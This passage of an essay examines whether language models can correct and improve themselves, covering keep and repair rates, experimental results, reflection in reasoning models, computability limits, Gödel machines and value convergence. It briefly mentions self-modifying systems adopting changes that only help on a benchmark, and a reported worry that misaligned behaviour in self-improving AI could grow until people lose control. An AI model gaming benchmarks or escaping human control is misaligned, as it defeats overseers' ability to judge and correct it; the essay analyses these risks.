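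The keep rate is 47/59, or about 0.80, and the repair rate is 27/41, or about 0.66. If both rates stayed the same in later rounds, accuracy would level off at 0.66 / (0.20 + 0.66), or about 76 per cent. Because the keep rate is only 0.14 higher than the repair rate, accuracy would reach 76.1 per cent after the second round and be within a tenth of a point of its final level after the third.

This was intrinsic self-correction, because the feedback came from the same model, which the researchers had prompted to act as a critic without access to the solutions. Given 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the critic judged only 55 of the 100 correctly, when guessing would average 50. Still, the revisions scored higher than the 59 per cent the model would have averaged if it had ignored its drafts and started again. So the draft or the criticism helped, unless the revision prompt made the model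 reason more carefully.

Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and on eight datasets covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge and reading. For five rounds, the software repeated the question and showed the model its latest answer, with no outside feedback. The researchers estimated the starting accuracy and the two rates from a single round and used them to predict the whole curve. They report that measured accuracy followed the predicted curves closely and approached the predicted ceiling without passing it. When they artificially raised or lowered the starting accuracy, the final accuracy was the same, as the formula predicts.

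### Steady accuracy and settled answers

A model's answers can keep changing after its accuracy has levelled off. Once Gemma's accuracy is steady, about 76 of every 100 puzzle answers are right and 24 are wrong. The next revision makes about a fifth of the right answers wrong and corrects about two thirds of the wrong ones. That is about 16 answers in each direction, so accuracy stays at 76 per cent even though about 31 per cent of the answers have switched between right and wrong.

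If every revision were an independent draw with these rates, a correct answer would stay correct through the next ten rounds only about one time in ten. With probability 1, every answer would keep switching forever. This would not be convergent revision, in which each answer changes only a finite number of times, even though accuracy would appear to level off after three rounds.

The counts don't establish that this happens, because they cover only one round. Perhaps the 27 repaired answers would have stayed right and the 12 broken ones wrong, and accuracy would have settled at 74 per cent after a single revision. An accuracy curve can't separate the possibilities either, however many rounds it covers, because the same 76 answers might be right every time, or a different 76. The close fit that Yang and colleagues found is therefore evidence that accuracy becomes steady, but it doesn't show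 whether individual answers do. Answering that question requires some measure of how often corrections oscillate as well as how often they converge. *CyberCorrect* (2026), which treats self-correction as a control system, proposes measuring both.

If the keep rate is exactly 1 and the repair rate is above zero, each wrong answer eventually becomes right and stays right. Yang and colleagues achieved a keep rate of 1 by adding a verifier with access to the correct answers, and accuracy climbed towards 100 per cent. But the verifier supplied the most helpful kind of external feedback, which also inflated some early self-correction results.

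A model can also reach a keep rate of 1 by never changing its answers. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which OLMo-3-7B reviewed its answers to 1,319 problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school maths questions. The same 533 answers were right before and after the review, and the other 786 stayed wrong. The model voted to keep its answer in 869 cases, and the software treated its reply as a vote to keep in another 432.

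### Whether the rates hold from round to round

The forecast for Gemma assumes that the rates stay constant from round to round. Yang and colleagues show the model only its latest answer, so the prompt contains no information about which round it is. This makes constant rates plausible for a single question, but the average repair rate over many questions can still fall. For example, if a model can repair half of its initial wrong answers and always does so in the first round, but never repairs the rest, its repair rate is 50 per cent in the first round and zero in the second.

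Li's experiment offers a rough check. Li gave 500 of the harder GSM8K problems to three models, DeepSeek-Chat, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, then asked each to correct the ones it had got wrong. In a separate test, each model could check its work and solve again for up to three rounds. The last column below projects the one-round correction rate over three rounds, assuming that the rate stays constant and no corrected answer becomes wrong again.

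| Model | First-try accuracy | Errors | Repaired in one round | Repaired within three rounds | Three rounds at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 5 (17%) | 6 (20%) | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 45 (27%) | 114 (68%) | 61% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 43 (29%) | 90 (61%) | 64% |

A constant rate fits the two weaker models reasonably well but fits DeepSeek badly, since DeepSeek repaired almost nothing after the first round. The two tests used different prompts, so this isn't a clean comparison, but we would expect this result if DeepSeek's remaining errors were hard for it to correct.

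Li concludes more broadly from the table that weaker models correct a larger share of their mistakes. The one-round difference could be chance, since five repairs out of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6 to 35 per cent, but the three-round gap is too large for that. Li attributes the pattern to strong models making fewer but deeper errors. The models classified their own errors, labelling 62 per cent of GPT-3.5's and 22 per cent of DeepSeek's as slips in calculation, which are easier to fix than misread problems. Nobody checked those labels by hand. The experiment also gave the models only wrong answers, so it could not measure how many correct answers the same prompts would have made wrong.

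A model that recognized more of its errors did not necessarily repair more of them. GPT-3.5 recognized 82 per cent of its wrong solutions as wrong and Claude only 10 per cent, yet they repaired similar shares of their errors. Claude presumably fixed many errors by solving the problem again.

Another count in Qi and colleagues' paper doesn't fit a constant repair rate. For 100 puzzles, they recorded how many revision steps Gemma needed to reach a correct answer. Only four puzzles took fewer than three steps, and 42 took exactly four. A repair rate of 66 per cent per step would fix about 88 per cent of errors within two steps. The two sets of counts are hard to reconcile unless a "step" means something different in each, which is a good reason not to rely on the 76 per cent figure.

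Reitich tested more directly whether measured rates carry over to new conditions, and often they didn't. On generated arithmetic problems, one pair of rates predicted accuracy to within about 0.8 percentage points when the new problems had the same mix of difficulty. When all the new problems were of one difficulty, the average error was 7.1 points. The rates also depend on what else is in the prompt. Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests and broke 28. When the prompt also included material written by another model, Mistral, Llama broke 100.

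A third test chained several model calls. Mistral answered a problem, answered it again after seeing Llama's solution, and passed the result to Qwen 2.5 to check and fix. Multiplying the rates for the separate steps predicts the final accuracy only if an answer's correctness is the only thing about it that affects later steps. On one held-out sample, this prediction missed by 12.1 points for pairs of linear equations and by 10.7 for the hardest arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type of problem reduced the errors to 1.7 and 6.2. Reitich concludes that the rates describe a particular operation on a particular set of tasks and aren't fixed properties of a model.

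### When another round helps

A round of revision raises accuracy if it repairs more answers than it breaks. In terms of the rates, this means

r / (1 − k) > a / (1 − a)

The right-hand side is 3 when accuracy is 75 per cent and 19 when it is 95 per cent. So to gain from revision, a model that breaks 5 per cent of its correct answers has to repair more than 15 per cent of its errors at 75 per cent accuracy, and more than 95 per cent of them at 95 per cent accuracy. A more accurate model has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to break, and if Li is right, its remaining errors are also the hardest to repair.

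In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng derive the same condition from control theory. A thermostat can keep a room at a target temperature because its thermometer is reliable. In self-correction, the model that revises the answers also judges them, so it is both heater and thermometer. Liu and Meng tested seven models on two sets of maths problems and one of commonsense questions. With repeated revision, OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. The other four, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. The two groups differed in how often they changed correct answers to wrong ones. The three models that avoided a loss did this less than 0.5 per cent of the time.

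A prompt that told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer first cut the rate at which it broke correct answers from 2 per cent to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. This is better evidence than a comparison between models, because only the prompt changed. The benefit was modest, since the prompt stopped the model from breaking correct answers but didn't make it good at correcting wrong ones.

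Zhang's survey is the largest, with 29 open-weight models on up to three tests each, for 82 combinations. A single unaided revision lowered accuracy in 39 of them. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from given correlations. In a separate experiment on BoolQ, 11 models revised the same first answers under five different instructions. All five lowered average accuracy. The drop was smallest with a neutral request to double-check and largest with instructions that pushed the model to change its answer.

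Some gains were very large, but the largest should be interpreted with care. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 17.4 to 43.0 per cent, with 381 wrong answers corrected and 44 right answers made wrong. The starting accuracy was strangely low, since a model of similar size in another study solved 88 per cent of the same kind of problem when it could write out its steps. Zhang's settings probably lowered the accuracy of the first answers, perhaps through strict formats or short length limits, and the second call may have let the model do work that it would normally do in the first.

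Zhang also trained small classifiers to predict from the first answer whether to trigger a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 per cent, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0. With another model, on Corr2Cause, the classifier never triggered a revision and missed a gain of nearly 28 points. Zhang calls these results exploratory. The method also isn't purely intrinsic self-correction, because the classifiers learned from labelled examples, so the decision to revise depended partly on the correct answers to other questions.

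### Reflection inside a single answer

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often reach an answer, write "wait", and carry on. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied this continued working in 3,427 solutions to competition and school maths problems from each of eight reasoning models. They used another language model to find every candidate answer in each solution, and counted the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection.

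More than 90 per cent of the models' reflections ended with the same answer as before or with another correct one. For most models, fewer than 2 per cent of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17 to 48 per cent of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

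Kang and colleagues also tested what reflections contribute to training. They fine-tuned two models on solutions cut off after the first, second, and so on up to the sixth candidate answer, keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on the six-candidate solutions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the one-candidate solutions, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later reflections.

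*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) looked for changes of direction anywhere in the reasoning and found that they were infrequent and that solutions containing them were less accurate. Moments that met a strict definition of insight, including a gain in performance at the change of direction, appeared in 1.79 per cent of samples. Models may change direction mostly when their reasoning is already going wrong, so the lower accuracy doesn't prove that changing direction does harm.

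Newer models do somewhat better on a different kind of task. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the placement of characters stand for a word or phrase. Solving these puzzles often requires dropping a first interpretation. The researchers compared the first and final answers within each piece of visible reasoning. The table shows six of the models.

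| Model | First answer right | Keep rate | Repair rate | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0% | 94.1% | 22.8% | 58.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 52.5% | 94.7% | 11.8% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.2% | 95.9% | 4.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.6% | 94.6% | 6.5% | 19.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 10.5% | 88.9% | 3.9% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5% | 100.0% | 11.9% | 15.9% |

All 11 models improved on their starting accuracy, by 0.6 to 11.4 points. Their failure to fix wrong answers limited these gains more than their changing correct answers to wrong ones. The models often noticed a conflict between their answer and the clues, but in a third to two thirds of those cases they made no useful revision. They also found better interpretations and then dropped them. Doubao 2.1 Pro abandoned 653 of the 1,084 improvements it found. Some of these figures are based on thin evidence. GPT-5.6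 Sol kept all of its correct first answers, but there were at most 18 of them, and its visible reasoning averaged about 100 characters per puzzle, so most of its reasoning was probably hidden.

Reasoning models look better at self-correction in tests with planted errors. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, used another model to insert a mistake, and had the first model continue as though it had written the mistake itself. In one problem, overtime paid 1.2 times the normal rate, but the altered text used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated the wrong wage, then wrote that the problem specified 1.2 and corrected the error.

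On GSM8K, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 96.4 per cent of problems normally and 89.3 per cent after a planted error. Llama 3.3 70B, which isn't a reasoning model, fell from 96.4 to 43.1 per cent, and Command R7B, the smallest model, fell from 88.0 to 10.8 per cent. QwQ, another reasoning model, solved 66.4 per cent after a planted error when the opening of the solution was in its own style, but only 24.0 per cent when a different model had written the opening. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a changed number that contradicts the question may be easier to spot than the mistakes models make naturally.

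This is consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that reflections rarely change anything. The planted errors came before the model had reached any answer, while Kang and colleagues counted only what followed the first candidate answer. If a model catches a slip halfway through and then gets the answer right, they count it as right on the first try. Together, the studies suggest that reasoning models do a good deal of useful correction before they reach an answer and rather little afterward.

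Language models sometimes fail to correct errors that they have the knowledge to fix. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented 14 non-reasoning models with the same errors both as someone else's work and as their own earlier text. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5 per cent of the errors in their own text that they could correct in someone else's. In two families of small models, adjusting the internal activity that tracks who is speaking was enough to trigger the correction.

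### How the results bear on the three positions

The closure argument covers every run that stops, and every run in these experiments stopped. Their results therefore could not have counted against it, even if Gemma had gone from 59 per cent to 100 or to zero.

The claim that convergent revision is more powerful than ordinary computation is about endless runs, and a five-round test can't show that an answer will never change again. The experiments can still provide evidence against assuming that a particular model converges, as Gemma's 39 switches in 100 answers do. A better test would follow each answer for hundreds of rounds and record every switch. Even a model whose answers all settled wouldn't have shown the extra power that the limit lemma describes, because the islander puzzles and similar problems are decidable.

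The third view, about time and memory, comes closest to being testable with these data. If revision helps by adding steps, it should help most when the first answer took few steps. The largest gains do seem to come from models whose first answers were cut short, and later reflection adds little after long reasoning. But these comparisons involve different models, prompts and problems, and few hold total computation fixed. A controlled test would compare a model using 2,000 tokens for a draft and a revision with the same model using 2,000 tokens for one attempt.

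Most of the tests also used problems of roughly one size, so they provide little evidence about complexity classes. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma on its own successful revisions on puzzles with two or three islanders, and tested it on larger puzzles as well. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 62.0 to 75.8 per cent on puzzles with two or three islanders, from 31.0 to 46.4 with four or five, and from 10.3 to 17.1 with six to eight. Training guided by the correct answers led to higher accuracy at every size, including 21.4 per cent on the largest puzzles, but accuracy still fell steeply as the puzzles grew. In a related experiment, three rounds of training on the model's own verdicts raised its single-attempt accuracy from 31.0 to 44.1 per cent, while the share of puzzles it could solve at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0 to 78.8 per cent.

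## What each view implies for claims about self-correcting and self-improving AI

The experiments covered a few rounds of revision on short problems. Some of the boldest claims about self-correcting AI concern much longer processes, such as a model that reflects until no errors remain, or a program that keeps rewriting the code it uses to rewrite itself. The three positions imply different things about these claims, each of which also depends on its own premise.

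### The claim that enough reflection removes a model's errors

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) hold a mild version of this claim in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They conclude that "the application of multi-round self-correction consistently enhances performance and eventually achieves convergence". They tested Zephyr-7B, a small language model, and used GPT-4 for tasks with images. The models revised their answers for five or ten rounds on six tasks, such as removing toxic language from text, and their scores rose and then levelled off.

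On two of the tasks (avoiding social stereotypes and resisting attempts to get around safety training), the score reached its best level in the first round and stayed there. But the researchers attached the first correction instruction to the original question, so the model had no earlier answer to revise in that round. The gain on these tasks over a model without instructions may have come entirely from a better prompt.

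A score can also level off while many errors remain. In the two-rate model, errors disappear only if revision never makes a correct answer wrong. If an AI gets 1 per cent of its correct answers wrong and fixes 20 per cent of its errors in each round of revision, its accuracy levels off at about 95 per cent.

Even a perfect keep rate may not eliminate errors if the repair rate falls with each round. Suppose the chance of repairing a particular error is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. The chance that the error survives an unlimited number of rounds is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 29 per cent.

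For undecidable problems, the closure argument rules out the claim for any model that eventually stops reflecting. It also rules out a perfect critic. If a program could always tell which of a model's yes-or-no answers about halting were right, another program could keep those answers, reverse the others, and solve the halting problem. Lu similarly separates a model's answers, which a program can compute, from their correctness, which needs its own analysis.

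The limit lemma gives the claim more support, since some endless processes eventually settle on the right answer to every halting question. But it gives no reason to think that a particular model's reflection is such a process, and an endless process can also settle on a wrong answer.

Most questions that people ask a model are decidable, so limits of time and memory matter more than undecidability. Further reflection can correct an error caused by taking too few steps, but not one caused by a missing fact. The claim therefore holds only if the model can fix every remaining error using what it already has, at a rate that doesn't fall towards zero, and without breaking correct answers.

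### The claim that improving the improver makes a system qualitatively stronger

The Gödel machine is a good test of this claim because it can rewrite all of its own software. Schmidhuber (2003) wrote in *Gödel Machines* that such machines can modify themselves "without essential limits apart from the limits of computability".

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a list of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial software, what it knows about its environment, and a utility function, which measures how well things are going. It then works as follows:

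1. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the software, together with attempted proofs that they are worth making.
2. It looks for a proof that switching to a rewrite now has higher expected utility than continuing to search.
3. When it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

In step 2, a proof that switching is better than continuing to search has to account for any better rewrites that further searching could find. Schmidhuber therefore calls each change globally optimal, given the utility function and consistent axioms. The proof also has to cover how a change affects all later changes, so the machine doesn't need a second improver to improve the first.

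In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the initial problem solver has a long set-up phase that earns nothing, while repeatedly pressing a lever would earn the maximum reward. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should interrupt the set-up and press the lever.

The machine's other gains can also be gains in speed. If some method finds proofs of difficulty k in f(k) steps, Schmidhuber's initial proof searcher needs at most a constant times f(k) steps, but the constant can be enormous. If the language for writing methods has ten instructions, a method 20 instructions long gets about 10⁻²⁰ of the searcher's time, so the constant is about 10²⁰. A rewrite could greatly reduce the constant without changing how fast the number of steps grows with k.

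No rewrite changes the machine's computability layer, because the simulation theorem covers every rewrite it could make. As Lu notes, proving that a rewrite raises utility is different from proving that the machine can decide something it couldn't before. Schmidhuber's phrase includes an exception for the limits of computability, so he and Lu don't disagree on this point.

With endless time and growing storage, a Gödel machine could also run the halting guesser, and its final answers would solve the halting problem. But it could do this before its first rewrite, so the extra power would not come from improving the way it improves itself.

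Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove. He thought this needn't worry us, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". I disagree, because engineers routinely adopt changes that have done well in tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine also uses tests instead of proofs, so it can adopt useful changes that nobody can prove are useful, as well as changes that help only on the benchmark.

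People who say "qualitatively stronger" may have in mind any of three properties that Lu separates:

| Property | What would establish it | Effect on the computability layer |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The system chooses lasting changes to the mechanism that governs its later revisions | None, if a program can carry out the changes with the same resources |
| Practical effectiveness | Successors do better or cost less, with the same starting point, resources and tests | None required, since large gains can occur within one layer |
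| Computational reach | A proof that the successor can decide a problem outside the old layer and everything inside it | The new layer is strictly larger |

An agent can be highly autonomous and still get worse, as one probably would if it replaced its improver with a random variant every night. Lu describes a 2026 paper by Duan and others that similarly distinguishes systems that pass on changes to their improvement mechanism from systems whose successors are shown to be better when given comparable budgets and assessed independently. Duan and others consider it an open question whether such gains accumulate reliably over generations.

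The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a scenario of full recursive self-improvement in which only computing power limits the pace of progress. This scenario concerns autonomy and effectiveness, and depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next. If every generation is 10 per cent better at research than the last, research ability reaches about 117 times its starting level after fifty improvements. If the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is half the one before, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent. Both sequences are compatible with the closure argument and the limit lemma, so only evidence about actual research can show which is closer to the truth.

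### The claim that a fixed system must stall

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, discusses the "bootstrap fallacy", the claim that "the notion of an unboundedly self-improving machine is a fallacy". Its supporters pointed to decades of learning programs that improved for a while and then stopped. The most famous were Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which Hall thinks came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted.

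Hall also reports two general arguments for the dictum. The first is that no known animal improves its own intelligence without limit. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, and individual humans don't show runaway improvement either. The second is about inductive bias, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some conclusions to others. A stronger bias makes learning faster but narrows what the learner can learn, so a learner fast enough to be useful can't be fully general.

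Hall nevertheless rejects the dictum. Evolution also searches for structures and builds on what it finds, so by the same reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life. Hall's main argument comes from science. Individual scientists have limited memories and lifespans and may become rigid in their thinking, but Hall sees no upper bound on what the scientific community can learn. If engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can also build one that imitates a whole scientific community.

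This is a good reply to the dictum, but the progress of science is weak evidence about how far a fixed system could get by reflection alone, because experiments keep bringing scientists new information from the world.

The closure argument sets a ceiling for a fixed system, but the system can keep improving below it. In the 1960s, Manuel Blum proved that some decidable problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, another is much faster on all but finitely many inputs. A system working on the problem therefore never has to run out of faster programs, although all of them are in the same layer. Finding them is harder, and Schmidhuber refers to Blum's theorem when discussing cases in which a Gödel machine can never prove that any rewrite is useful.

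Letting a machine revise its answers without ever halting raises the ceiling on what it can compute by one Turing jump, but doesn't remove it. The best support for the claim that self-improvement must stall is that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so it can't keep finding better ones forever. But one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of eight billion possible states, so this limit doesn't help predict the next decade. Predicting a stall on any practical timescale requires the further premise that useful improvements will soon become too hard to find.

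Recent evidence counts against that premise, at least so far. Hall, although optimistic, predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by 2026 Anthropic's model was writing most of the company's code. Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's success rate rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026.

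In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's post put the share at under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, and people still supervised the work.

None of this shows whether a computability layer has changed. The estimate measures who leads the work, which is closer to autonomy than to reach. If Claude's share rose to 100 per cent while the research stayed the same, Claude would do everything that people used to do, but no new problem would become decidable. An ordinary program could also have produced the same results, as is true of any finite record of successes.

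A slowdown wouldn't show that the system had reached the limit of its layer either, because the cause could be expensive chips or a shortage of good ideas. Anthropic also keeps adding data, hardware, experimental results and human decisions, so its progress doesn't show whether a fixed system, cut off from all of these, would stall.

### The claim that reflection leads to the right values

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, recalls holding a version of this belief at sixteen. He thought that to make a friendly AI, he only had to create "a really powerful self-improving optimization process and wave it cheerily on its way". He later called this a huge philosophical blunder.

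Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal relies on humanity's reflection instead of the AI's own. The AI would try to work out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wished to be. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew this, so in Yudkowsky's sense he wants box B.

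Extrapolation like this might never settle. Yudkowsky imagines someone who wouldn't want a banana if they got one, but would complain if they didn't. An AI that kept revising its plan to suit this person would switch back and forth forever. If an AI met too much contradiction or unpredictability, Yudkowsky wanted it to leave the question open and call a programmer, or to shut down safely. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists as one of the proposal's main problems that human values may not converge.

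Reflection can also settle on the wrong values. As a toy example, let a number x between 0 and 1 measure how much weight an AI gives to honesty, and let each round of reflection replace x with 3x² − 2x³. An AI that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.648, then to about 0.72, and approaches 1, while one that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.352, then to about 0.28, and approaches 0. Both converge under the same rule, but the starting weight determines whether the AI ends up giving honesty full weight or none.

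Yudkowsky recognized that different starting definitions of what people want might fall into different "self-consistent attractors", and he was willing to accept several endpoints if all of them were good places to live. All starting points would lead to the same endpoint if there were a moral argument that every open-minded person had to accept, but he doubted that such an argument exists.

Liu and colleagues' experiments are a small-scale example of convergence in either direction. They trained a classifier to detect toxic text and used it to measure the toxicity of the concepts active inside Zephyr-7B. The measure settled on the non-toxic side when every round included a moral instruction, and on the toxic side when every round included an immoral one. In a third test, they added immoral instructions in rounds 2, 5 and 8 of an otherwise moral conversation. Measured toxicity immediately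 rose sharply each time, so the earlier moral rounds had given little protection.

Toxicity is only a small part of what people mean by values, and Zephyr-7B is a small, older model. Other early studies also differ on how deep moral self-correction is. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) found in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that models with at least 22 billion parameters could avoid harmful outputs when told to, which they saw as grounds for "cautious optimism". But those models were following a standard people gave them.

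*Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) suggests that moral self-correction can be superficial. In text generation, models added more acceptable text without recognizing the immoral statements already in their responses. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) reports that models were neither morally sensitive nor able to use external feedback effectively.

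The theorems limit what reflection can achieve, though they don't define the right values. In a fixed system, the starting state and the rules determine where reflection will end. If people could want either of two things, and the AI can't observe anything that reveals which, its reflection will end in the same place either way. The limit lemma doesn't help, because an AI whose values had settled would have no general way to know that they had. More time and memory could help the AI work out the consequences of its values, but they wouldn't correct a bad starting point.

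The claim therefore assumes both that the AI's reflection converges and that its starting point leads to the right values. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has a related worry that occasional misaligned behaviour in self-improving systems might multiply and become harder to understand, until people could no longer control the systems.

Yudkowsky considered adding an outside check, a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. The judge's decision would be external feedback, but it wouldn't prove that the values were right. Yudkowsky expected that even a good future would contain something that horrified people today, just as America in 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800. A judge might therefore reject a good outcome, or approve a bad one because it looked familiar.

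### What a claim about self-correction should specify

Suppose a company announces that its coding agent corrects its own mistakes and keeps getting better. To judge this claim, we first need to know the agent's resources, including its tools, its stored memory, any help from people and any hidden tests that determine when it stops.

The company should also define what counts as a correct answer and which inputs its claim covers. According to Lu, a claim about a fallible model has to specify both. It should also distinguish a guarantee for each question from an average over many questions.

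The stopping rule determines which theorems apply. An agent that always stops after five rounds falls under the closure argument. If the company means that the agent's answers will eventually be right, it should state whether users can tell when they are right.

Finally, the claim needs limits on time, memory and cost. For a self-improving agent, those limits must also cover finding and testing the improvements. Lu recommends giving two improvers the same starting points, resources and improvement budgets, then comparing how well their successors perform. A stronger final agent doesn't by itself show which part of the process made it stronger.

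A better announcement might report a test on 500 new bugs, in which the agent had no access to the hidden tests or the internet. The agent stopped after five rounds, or earlier if a round changed nothing, and used at most 20,000 tokens per bug. It fixed 40 per cent of the bugs in its first drafts and 52 per cent after revision. The same model fixed 47 per cent when it used up to 20,000 tokens on a single attempt. Extra computation alone could then explain seven of the 12 percentage points gained, and the other five would be evidence that revision was a better use of that computation.
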